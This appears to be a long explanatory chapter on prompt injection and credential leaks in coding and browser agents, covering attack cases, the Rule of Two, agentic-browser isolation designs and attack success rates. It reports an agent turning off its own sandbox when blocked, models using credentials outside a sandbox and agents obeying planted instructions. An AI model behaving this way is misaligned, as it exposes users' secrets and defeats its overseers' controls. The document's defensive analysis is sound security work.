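In PromptArmor's demonstration, *h* was the parent agent. The influence path ran directly from the guide to the parent, and the data path ran from the parent through the browser subagent to webhook.site. A developer who relied on the file tool's setting would have left the parent out of *H(c)*, although the parent could read the file through its terminal.

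An attacker who wants to misuse a credential without copying it, for instance to issue a refund, needs only the influence path. The graph also leaves out accidents, such as an agent pasting a key into a public bug report.

When both conditions hold, a leak is possible but not certain, because the model may ignore the planted instructions. The whole attack is at most as likely to succeed as its least likely step. Better training can make a step less likely to succeed, but the attack becomes impossible if a step is removed.

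Now suppose that the developer of the online shop divides the payment task among three agents:

- A reader subagent fetches the integration guide and returns a summary.
- The parent agent edits the code and runs tests. It can open the settings file with the payment key, and its shell can reach only the payment provider.
- A browser subagent opens addresses that the parent gives it and reports only whether each page loaded.

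A hostile guide can cause a leak by only one route. It influences the parent through the reader. The parent can read the key and passes it to the browser subagent, which sends it to the logging site. Removing any link in this route prevents the leak, and so does moving the key out of the parent's reach.

| What the developer removes | One way to do it | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
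| Guide → reader | Let the reader open only pages that the developer has checked | Research on the open web |
| Reader → parent | Send the summary to the developer instead | Automatic use of the findings |
| The parent's access to the key | Keep the key in a service that the parent cannot read | Tests that load the key directly |
| Parent → browser subagent | Have ordinary code supply a fixed set of addresses | The parent's choice of pages to test |
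| Browser subagent → logging site | Allow only the shop's and the provider's sites | Browsing anywhere else |

In real products, a secret usually has more than one way out. If the parent's shell can reach the whole internet, the parent can send out the key without the browser subagent, and the changes in the last two rows stop working. In November 2025, Antigravity's parent agent had several other exits. Using one rule for more than one exit reduces the risk of missing one. According to Agentpedia, Google's permissions guide now says that the rule for reading web addresses can also determine which sites the sandboxed terminal may reach.

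Outsiders may also have extra ways to influence the parent. Suppose the browser subagent returns the text of each page instead of only reporting whether it loaded. If it opens a payment dashboard that displays a customer's note, the customer can influence the parent through the subagent's report. Checking the reader's pages would not prevent that.

Moving the payment key out of the parent's reach still protects it in both cases, since neither new route leads to an agent that can read it. The move does not protect other credentials in the same files. Where an agent must see a key, Willison recommends using one from a non-production account with a strict spending limit, so that a leak costs less.

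### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers often use shorter tests that do not require a graph. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving an agent tools that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to steal the data. An agent with all three provides a complete route for a leak on its own, because hostile text can reach it and it can send the data out.

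Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's list and on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

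Property C is broader than Willison's third item because it also covers damage, such as a fraudulent refund, even if the attacker learns nothing. If an agent needs all three properties and cannot start a new session with an empty context window, Meta requires supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents. A research assistant with properties A and C browses the web in a sandbox without any saved sign-ins. An internal coding agent with properties B and C works on production systems, but its developers filter what it reads by author. An agent may also change its properties during a session. It could start with internet access and no private data, then make a one-way switch to internal systems with outside communication turned off.

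Meta gives no figures for how many attacks the rule prevents. It warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance if a user approves a request without reading it, and says developers still need least privilege.

### Whether opening a web address is an external action

Both tests depend on what counts as communicating with the outside. By convention, an ordinary request for a web page retrieves something without changing anything. In an online discussion of PromptArmor's attack, one developer argued similarly that the browser subagent had not changed any external state, because it had only sent an ordinary request. The developer pointed out that clicking a search result also changes something at the search company, and asked where one would draw the line.

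The objection has some force against another participant's first summary of property C, which mentioned only changes of state. But Meta's wording also includes external communication, and its research assistant counts as having C partly because it sends requests to arbitrary addresses. Willison's test gives the same answer, since a request can carry stolen data even if it changes nothing on the server.

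A support reply in x43's *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, from July 2026, mentions separate lists for "Read URLs" and "Execute URLs" and advises a user tired of approval prompts to enter an asterisk, which stands for every address, in both. Permission to read any address is enough to let a subagent send out a key. Embrace The Red similarly warns that even an MCP tool marked as read-only can leak data.

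Meta's hypothetical travel assistant has a narrower permission, which lets it open addresses from trusted sources but not addresses it has written itself. The sources have to be trusted because a hostile page could offer a different address for every letter and digit, and the agent could then spell out a key by opening the matching addresses in order. Chrome also checks addresses that a model has written, as the next section describes.

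### When each agent passes and the group fails

The Antigravity parent agent fails the Rule of Two by itself because it read a stranger's web page, could open the secrets file, and had several ways to send data out. Dividing the work among agents can make a system appear to pass the rule without making it safer.

In the three-agent version of the payment task, the reader has A and C because it reads strangers' pages and sends requests to fetch them. The parent has B and C because it can open the key and change the shop's code. The browser subagent has A and C because it visits websites in a profile with no saved sign-ins. Each agent passes because it has only two properties, but together they still complete the route from the guide to the logging site.

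The count is wrong because a message from one agent can give another agent a new property. The reader's summary may contain text from the hostile guide, so the parent also has property A and fails the test. The browser subagent gains property B if the parent sends it an address containing the key. To apply the rule correctly, a developer has to follow both instructions and data from one agent to the next.

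Treating the whole group as one agent would also catch the problem, but it would reject some designs that are safe from this attack. If the reader sends its summary only to the developer, the group still has all three properties, but the hostile guide no longer has a path to the parent. The path returns if the developer pastes the summary into the parent's chat. Meta's explanation of the rule allows for such designs, since its stated aim is to stop an attack from completing the chain from A to B to C.

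Starting a new session does not always keep the guide's text from reaching the parent either, because the parent can still read it in a summary that the reader saved in the project folder.

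## Browser agents that act inside signed-in sessions

In the Antigravity demonstration, the parent agent found the secret and the browser subagent only sent it out. A browser agent working in the developer's everyday profile can do both, because the profile is already signed in to the payment dashboard, the code host and the developer's email. The browser rule that separates these sites from one another applies to scripts on web pages and does not restrain an agent.

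### Cookies, origins and the same-origin policy

A browser attaches the payment dashboard's session cookie to requests to that site, whatever prompted them. If the browser had no other rules, a script on a hostile page could request the dashboard in the background and read the developer's payment records in the reply.

The *same-origin policy* prevents this. A page's *origin* is the combination of scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number in its address. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the rule as *o(k) = o(s)*, where *k* is the page whose script requests data, *s* is the page that holds the data, and *o* gives a page's origin. The browser allows access only if the two origins are equal. All three parts must match, so the http and https versions of a page have different origins, as do `www.example.com` and `example.com`.

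The policy also applies within a single tab. A page can display another site's page in an embedded frame, or *iframe*, but neither page's scripts can read the other page unless that page explicitly allows it. The policy restricts only transfers that scripts make automatically, so a user can still choose to copy an order number from the dashboard and paste it into an email.

### How an agent carries data between origins

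An agent can copy and paste between pages as a user does, but it may be following instructions from one of those pages. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes an attack that needs no programming error in the browser. The attacker's page embeds a page from a site where the user is signed in, such as a bank. When the user visits the attacker's page and asks the agent for a summary, planted text instructs the agent to include the embedded page and enter the summary in a form, which then submits itself to the attacker. The attacker's script gets the contents of the bank's page without reading that page, because the agent types them into the attacker's page, where the script is allowed to read them.

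This version works only if the bank lets other sites embed its page and the browser sends the bank's cookie from inside a frame. In the reverse version, a hostile advertisement in a frame can steal from the page around it.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in January and February 2026. They completed the attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access for the attack to work if a prompt injection succeeded. They conclude that the same-origin policy in these products is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox had a more limited view of the page and were safer but could do less.

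Google, Microsoft and Brave responded constructively to the report. OpenAI declined it because it did not include a full prompt injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by publication. According to *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* (2026), a personal website's survey of vendors' documentation, Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026 and OpenAI moved Atlas's browsing features into the ChatGPT desktop app.

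What an agent reads on a sensitive site stays in its context window, so an attacker can try to extract it later without using a frame. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for this case. The user first has the agent do a task involving private information, for instance on an airline or insurance page, and then sends it to a page where an attacker has planted text. Most of the pages were imitations, with invented personal data. A run counted as a violation only if the exact information the attacker wanted appeared on the second page.

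Atlas had 99 violations in 150 runs in total. Comet's rate was between 61% and 67%, depending on which of three models it used. The planted text asked for the specific information the agent had just handled, but a real attacker would often have to guess what that information was. Leaks also seem to depend on how much of the page the attacker controls. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on imitations of Google Forms, where an attacker can write the whole form, but in 12 of 30 on imitations of GitHub, where an attacker can only post an issue or a comment.

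Those runs used attack text written by hand. Wang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the text repeatedly and keep the versions that worked best. They could automate this only for open-source browsers. In one of these, BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, the average violation rate on imitation Reddit pages rose from about 20% to about 54%. A low rate against fixed wording is therefore weak evidence that a browser would resist an attacker who can keep revising the text.

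Agents can also leak data when nobody is attacking. When a user asked BrowserOS to summarise everything on a page that had another site embedded in a frame, and to put the summary in a text box, the agent copied the embedded site's data into the box every time. Wang and colleagues saw no accidental leaks when the agent visited two harmless pages one after the other.

### What Chrome's debugging protocol exposes

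The agents in these tests are built into the browser or run as extensions. Coding tools often control Chrome from outside, through the *Chrome DevTools Protocol*, the interface that Chrome's own debugging tools use. A program with a full connection can click and type, take screenshots, record network traffic and run JavaScript in open pages. It can also request the browser's cookies, including those that websites hide from page scripts.

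The same-origin policy does not stop a browser agent that acts inside a signed-in session. If the agent runs a script in a dashboard's page, the browser treats the script as the dashboard's own. If the agent copies the session cookie, it has a bearer credential that may keep working on another computer.

How much a model can do with a signed-in browser depends on the coding tool. A model that can only click, type and read pages can misuse the signed-in accounts but cannot directly request all the cookies. A tool that runs any script the model writes gives it much more access. A subagent with a shell may not need the browser tools at all, because Chrome's debugging port has no password and any program on the machine that can reach it can connect.

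Google restricted this route in 2025 because thieves were using it to steal cookies. Since version 136, Chrome has ignored the start-up options for remote debugging when it uses its default data folder. Developers who use those options must choose another folder, which does not contain their everyday sign-ins unless they add them. The restriction does not cover every way to connect, since Gemini CLI can attach to a Chrome window that is already running.

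### Attacks that mislead the model

In August 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, published an early demonstration of an attack on Perplexity's Comet. The attacker hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack* reports that when the user asked only for a summary of the page, the agent went to the user's email and passed on what it found. Perplexity tried twice to fix the problem, but Brave said neither attempt fully resolved it, according to TechSpot's *Researchers warn of security flaws in AI-powered browsers*.

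In mid-2026, the browser-security company LayerX published an attack it calls BioShocking. The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent learns that ordinary rules do not apply. The last step requires the agent to open another page of the game and copy some text, but the address redirects to the user's GitHub repository. The agent finds login details for a server there and submits them as its answer, which sends them to the attacker.

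The redirect does not break the same-origin policy, because a site may send a visitor to any other site. The first site normally cannot read what the visitor finds there, but in this case the agent brought the text back.

LayerX reports that its attack worked on all six products it tried: Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The login details were in a harmless file that LayerX had prepared, and the company doesn't say how many attempts it made, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often. Before publishing, LayerX submitted five of its reports to vendors in October 2025 and the one to Anthropic in January 2026. It lists Atlas as fixed and says Anthropic's patch failed. Perplexity closed the report, and the other three vendors did not respond. OpenAI has withdrawn Atlas, so none of the products still available has a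 fix that LayerX confirms.

LayerX recommends that the agent ask the user before reading anything in a signed-in account. That would have interrupted this attack even if the model still acted as if the game were real, provided that ordinary code triggered the prompt and the user did not approve it out of habit.

### Flaws in the browser shell

The *browser shell* is the ordinary software around the model that displays pages, opens files and draws the address bar. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security disclosed flaws, which it named EMBRACE, in the browsers built into five coding assistants. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* explains that vendors had relaxed normal browser rules so that an agent could preview a local project or read an open tab. In each product, these changes broke one of three rules: a page cannot run commands on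 the computer, a local file cannot read other files, and only the browser writes the address bar.

| Product | What failed | State on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button, and the command ran after one key press by the user | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could choose the address shown in the address bar, for example above a false sign-in form | Fixed on 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |
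| Codex | A local page could read any file on the disk | Open |
| VS Code | A background script started by a local page could read files outside the project | Open |
| Claude Desktop | The same flaw as in VS Code | Not among the open flaws; no date given for a fix |

The file-reading attack requires the developer to open a hostile project and click a link that the assistant displays. On Forever's test machine, the page then collected and sent out SSH keys, `.env` files and access tokens for a package registry. The model does not control whether those files are read or sent, so training it to resist planted instructions would not fix the vulnerability.

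Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the user must first mark the project as trusted. Forever's researcher replied that everyone does this because the assistants are unusable otherwise. Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. OpenAI had not answered Forever's report from July. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also advertising, but considers the technical details well documented.

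Copilot's false address is also purely a shell flaw, but it can mislead the model too, because the agent's list of tabs repeated it. An agent that checked which site it was on before signing in would have got the wrong address.

Cursor's case involves both the shell and the model. The page showed the agent text that was hidden from the developer, and the agent took it as a command. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. A vendor can patch the display and prevent the agent from turning off its own sandbox. The model's tendency to follow the hidden text is harder to remove, although it varied and the attack did not always work.

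### Chrome's limits on where an agent can read and act

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* recommended extending the same-origin policy to AI agents. Google had described a design of this kind a month earlier in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). Google assumed that a hostile page may mislead the model that plans the agent's actions, so the design limits what that model can see and do.

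For each task, Chrome's design has two sets of origins:

- *Read-only* origins, whose content the model may see.
- *Read-writable* origins, where the agent may also click and type.

A *gating function* decides whether each origin the planner proposes is relevant to the task. It does not see untrusted web content, so text on a page cannot persuade it to approve that page's origin. If an iframe's origin is in neither set, Chrome does not show the frame to the model. This would stop the attack with the embedded bank page unless the bank is part of the task.

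Suppose the developer asks Chrome's agent to read the payment guide and set up the dashboard. The guide's site should be read-only and the dashboard read-writable. A hostile guide could still influence the planner, but the agent could not post payment records on the guide's site or open the developer's email. If the task also included asking a question in the guide's forum, the forum would have to be writable. The agent could then copy payment records into its post without leaving the permitted origins.

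To prevent leaks through web addresses, Chrome accepts an address written by the model only if it is known and public. An address made up to contain a payment key should fail this check. The check is ordinary code, so text on a page cannot override it. An attacker with many known addresses could still use them to spell out a key.

The origin sets do not protect the dashboard itself from a misled planner, which could issue a refund there. Chrome addresses this with the *User Alignment Critic*, a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered web page, so planted text cannot reach it directly. After a veto, the planner has to revise its plan, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user. A variant of the critic also vets any new origin that the agent proposes to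 open or that a page redirects to. This check should catch steps like LayerX's redirect to GitHub, since a puzzle does not require the user's repository.

The critic's narrow view protects it but also leaves it with less information. If the developer asks for a refund to a customer, a refund matches the request, and the critic may be unable to detect that the guide has changed the recipient. Page authors may also influence the critic indirectly if the metadata includes text that the planner wrote after reading their page.

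Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent tries to get permission or leaves the last step to the user. Another model scans each page for prompt injection. Chrome's password manager can enter a stored password after the user agrees, without giving the agent's model direct access to the password. This keeps the password from being copied, but the agent can still use the account after sign-in.

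Parker gives no attack success rates for this design, although Google uses them internally to test changes. The first release tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not distinguish sites where the agent may only read from sites where it may also act. It is unclear whether Chrome now tracks both sets.

Later tests suggest that the protection was incomplete. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the preconditions for cross-origin theft in Chrome with Gemini about two months after Google published the design. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated takeovers of five agents, including Gemini in Chrome. According to Notebookcheck, an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, without the victim clicking anything. Google's design assumes that the planner can be taken over, so what matters more is what the agent could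 still do afterwards. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) lists data theft and unauthorised actions among the results for the browsers as a group, but does not break them down by product.

### Labels that follow the data

Chrome's origin sets treat all writable sites in a task alike. Wang and colleagues propose a finer control called SOPGuard, which labels the text an agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. If the agent combines text from the dashboard and the guide into a summary, the summary gets both labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it stops and prompts the user. In the forum example, it would prompt the user before the agent pasted payment records into a post, even though both sites belong to the task.

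The hard part is deciding which sources a new sentence depends on. SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier texts it used, because labeling everything the agent writes with every site it has visited would interrupt the user constantly. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the predicted labels overlapped with those of human annotators by at least 95.5% on average when the agent had read text from two to ten origins.

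In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on the benchmark to zero, both with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in the share of tasks completed. But the zero means that no data crossed without the user being asked, and in real use some people will approve transfers they should refuse. The labels also come from a model that may have just read the attacker's text, so an attacker who can trick the agent into copying a payment record might also trick it into reporting the wrong source.

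The same experiments tested five programs designed to detect planted text, and none was both sensitive and precise. One of them, WebSentinel, missed almost no attacks but flagged between 6% and 44% of harmless pages, depending on the site. Programs of this kind also could not catch the accidental leaks, because those pages contain no planted text.

### Rules for web requests

Origin sets and labels do not distinguish between actions on a single site, so an agent allowed to act on the payment dashboard could use any of its functions. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead applies rules to the HTTP requests that the browser sends to a website's server.

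The requests a browser agent sends to a server show what it is doing more clearly than its clicks and key presses do. The same click can open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. On GitLab, a code-hosting site, one type of request adds an SSH key to the user's account, whichever button or page triggered it. Agents can also easily get around a ban on particular tools. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from going directly to the website Hacker News, it found the site through a search engine and clicked on the result.

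CELLMATE works in three steps:

1. The website's developers publish an *agent sitemap*, which lists the site's requests and what each one does. They or another trusted party also write policies, such as one that allows comments on issues and nothing else, or one that limits an order to a certain amount.
2. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the matching policies and fills in details such as the amount.
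3. A browser extension checks each request from the agent's session and blocks those that the policies do not allow.

For the payment task, a policy could let the agent view payments and make a test purchase, but block refunds and new API keys. A hostile guide might still lead the agent to press the refund button, but the policy would stop the request before it reached the provider, even if the model did not detect the attack.

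According to Meng and colleagues, CELLMATE's policies blocked the attacks in WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, and increased response time by 7.25% to 15%. In a separate test, current models chose and filled in the right policies with an overall accuracy above 94%, which leaves up to 6% of cases with a wrong policy. The overall figure does not show how many of those policies were too strict, which would make the task fail, and how many were too loose, which could allow an attacker some harmful actions.

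CELLMATE does not track where data came from, so if its policy allows comments on GitHub, it cannot distinguish a useful comment from one that contains the developer's private email address. SOPGuard could catch the leak if the address came from another site. The two controls could complement each other, though Meng and colleagues did not test them together.

The design also assumes that the agent works only within web pages and cannot open local files, change browser settings or use developer tools. A coding agent with a shell or a full debugging connection does not meet this condition. The prototype handles only tasks that the user gives in a single message. It also needs sitemaps, which Meng and colleagues hope websites will publish to protect their customers. Until enough sites do, a company could write sitemaps and policies for the few services its agents use.

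### Signed-in and separate profiles

Developers can avoid many of these problems by giving the agent a browser profile with few or no sign-ins. The profile has no session cookies for accounts it is not signed in to, so a hostile page cannot make the agent use those accounts.

| Profile | What a misled agent can reach through the browser | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday profile | Every account that is signed in, and other accounts if the browser fills in their passwords | Very little is out of reach |
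| Separate profile with selected accounts | Those accounts | Tasks that need any other account |
| Separate profile with a test account | Test data, and whatever else the test account permits | Checks on real payments or customers |
| Fresh or logged-out profile | Public pages, and private pages that need no sign-in | Anything behind a sign-in |

Much of the payment task doesn't require the developer's accounts. The agent can use a logged-out browser profile to read the guide and test the checkout page on the developer's machine. It can use a test account to check whether a test purchase arrived. Only checking real payments requires the developer's own sign-in, and the developer can do that by hand or in a separate session where the agent has not read the guide.

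A browser agent can still expose private data when its profile is logged out. Many companies have internal pages that anyone on the office network can open, and developers often run test servers without passwords on their own machines. If the browser runs on that network or machine, the agent can read those pages too. It can also send out, in its web requests, any secret that the parent agent puts in its task message, as happened in the Antigravity case.

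A separate profile also protects less as it accumulates sign-ins, until it resembles the user's everyday profile. A temporary profile avoids this, but the user has to sign in again for each task that needs an account, often with a second factor.

When Claude's Cowork browser first starts, users choose which sites' sign-ins to import, and banking and email sites are unselected by default, according to *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live*. The business version of Microsoft's agent in Edge blocks access to passwords and payment methods and asks the user to step in when a task needs them. Cursor's built-in browser keeps separate cookies for each workspace, so one project's sign-ins need not be available in another.

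Other products share sign-ins widely. Grok Bot, xAI's cloud agent, runs all of a user's bots on one cloud computer with the same logins, and its documentation warns users not to treat separate bots as a security boundary. Devin, a coding agent, can store a signed-in browser profile for a whole organisation, and each new session starts with it. The profile's session cookies are credentials, so any agent that starts with the profile can use the accounts. Devin's documentation says the profile contains "session state, not credentials" because it leaves out saved passwords.

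*Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* describes local browsers as the most secure because the credentials never leave the user's machine. Keeping them there does reduce the harm from a breach of the vendor's cloud. For prompt injection, however, the number of accounts signed in to the profile matters more than where the browser runs. A hostile page can do less harm in a cloud browser signed in only to a test account than in a developer's everyday profile on a laptop.

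Separate profiles restrict only what an agent does through the browser. If a subagent also has a shell under the developer's account, it can still reach the folder that holds the developer's everyday profile. *User Profiles* (2025) found that any program able to write to a user's home directory could change the browser's configuration files to install code in the browser or redirect its traffic through an attacker's server. A coding agent with a shell therefore needs its own operating-system account or virtual machine as well as its own profile.

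## How far model training and user approval help

A separate profile or machine limits what a misled agent can do. Vendors also try to make the agent harder to mislead by training the model to ignore planted instructions and by screening what it reads. If that fails, an approval prompt may give the user a chance to stop the harmful step. Training, screening and approval prompts don't remove the path between a hostile page and a credential, so it matters how often they fail.

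### Training and detectors

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, a language model it built to find prompt injections that work. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that attacker and defender learn together through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. It earns a reward when the defending model makes a mistake, and the defender earns one when it resists the attack and finishes its original task. If the defender didn't have to finish the task, it could score well by ignoring every instruction in a document.

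GPT-Red discovered an attack method that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but fools the newer GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. In its tests, OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no rise in refusals of harmless requests. But training on more attacks does not always help. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports a case in which it made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

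A *detector* is a separate program, often another model, that checks text before the agent reads it or an action before a tool carries it out. Anthropic's auto mode checks both, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines a detection service called Prompt Shields with "spotlighting", which sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the model's input.

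A detector that reads web pages will miss some attacks or raise false alarms, as WebSentinel did. A check on actions can catch an attempt to send out a key regardless of the text that caused it, but it may not flag a package installation when the task requires one.

### Current success rates

Developers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate depends heavily on whether the attacks are *fixed* (written in advance) or *adaptive* (revised by the attacker after each failure). It also depends on the number of attempts and on whether detectors and other safeguards are running.

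The table's figures for OpenAI's model come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, so the table gives Opus 5's rates as a rough upper limit for Opus 5.5. Those rates come from The Space Lab and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic also notes that, in some cases, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

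| Model and task | Attacks | Safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect injection | Generated by GPT-Red | — | 0.21%, averaged over queries to the model |
| GPT-6 Astra, coding, tool and computer use | Fixed set of 1,810 | On | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, tool and computer use | Fixed set of 1,130 | — | 0.2% in one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, browser use | Anthropic's browser test | Off | 3.70% |
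| Claude Opus 5, browser use | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | On | 0% |

The security company Gray Swan supplied both fixed sets of attacks, but the two vendors' results are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% within 15 attempts in OpenAI's comparison and 20.0% in Anthropic's, so the attacks or settings must have differed. The attacks on Astra also date from the first months of 2026, before its release, so nobody had adapted them to it.

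Even if the 129 scenarios in the last row were a random sample of what attackers try, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

Failure rates have nevertheless fallen quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77% of the time on the indirect attacks in the first row, about 18 times as often as Astra. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Of those attacks, 8.0% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the rates were 12.0% and 2.4%. Developers can run simple searches on smaller models, so a test of the parent's model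 may understate the risk from the subagent that reads the web.

Attack success also depends heavily on the type of task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

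These tests provide little evidence about text that one agent sends another. OpenAI tested such text by placing instructions on a simulated message board, for example to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so the rates do not predict how often it would occur in ordinary use. OpenAI did not measure communication between agents that work for the same user in the same Codex set-up, as a parent and its subagents do, although it noticed such communication in internal testing.

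An agent may also take credentials when no attacker is involved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also flagged more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

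### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks does not measure how it performs once attackers have studied it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve proposed defences against attackers who adapted to them. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, reports that human testers got past all twelve and concludes that only adaptive attacks are useful for judging a defence. The models in the table are newer than the Nasr paper, so its result does not give their failure rate.

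An attacker usually cannot watch a stranger's agent and rewrite a hostile page after each failure, but anyone can buy a coding tool and practise on their own copy first. OpenAI showed that such practice can carry over to a live target. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting an item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

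Two tests of Claude Code's auto mode gave very different results, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026). A firm working for Anthropic had no successes in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. The researcher behind Embrace The Red succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts, using an attack that did not tell the model what to do. A detector that searches for planted instructions may miss such an attack.

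Cisco tested 15 models from five companies with both single attempts and longer conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, letting the attacker keep talking to the model raised the attack success rate from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Amazon's three models did better in the longer conversations. The attackers typed directly to the models, so these rates do not apply to web pages, but they show that ranking models by single attempts can put them in the wrong order.

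Outside testers still report successful attacks on the newest models. PromptArmor claims to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long business tasks.

### The agentjacking test

In June 2026, Tenet Security published an attack it calls *agentjacking*, which delivers hostile text through Sentry, a tool that collects error reports from running software. Outsiders can submit reports because the key a website uses to send them is public by design. An attacker's report can contain text that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. If a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and may run the commands in it with the developer's full access.

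Muncaster (2026) reports in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that Tenet claimed an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet says it confirmed that the attack would work against more than 100 real targets, and it found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept such reports. The agents ran the commands even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

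Tenet specialises in security for AI agents and benefits commercially from an alarming result. Muncaster's account does not give the number of attempts, the model versions or a separate rate for each agent, so no one can properly compare the 85% with the rates in system cards. A high rate is still plausible, because the developer has asked the agent to act on error reports and the hostile report looks like the others. Giving the work to a subagent would not help if the subagent inherited a shell under the same account.

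### How small rates add up

Suppose that each hostile page has a probability *p* of misleading an agent into doing what the attacker wants, and that the agent reads *n* such pages. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attack attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is about 63%. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, the chance is still about 33%. One success may be enough for an attacker who wants a bearer credential.

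The formula counts only hostile pages, and most pages contain no attack. A developer might take years to encounter 200 hostile pages, while a company with thousands of developers would reach that number much sooner. McKerchar cites a Google study of public web pages that found injections ranging from pranks to attempted data theft, with malicious attempts up 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. He still calls the threat "mostly theory", since the best-known examples are researchers' demonstrations.

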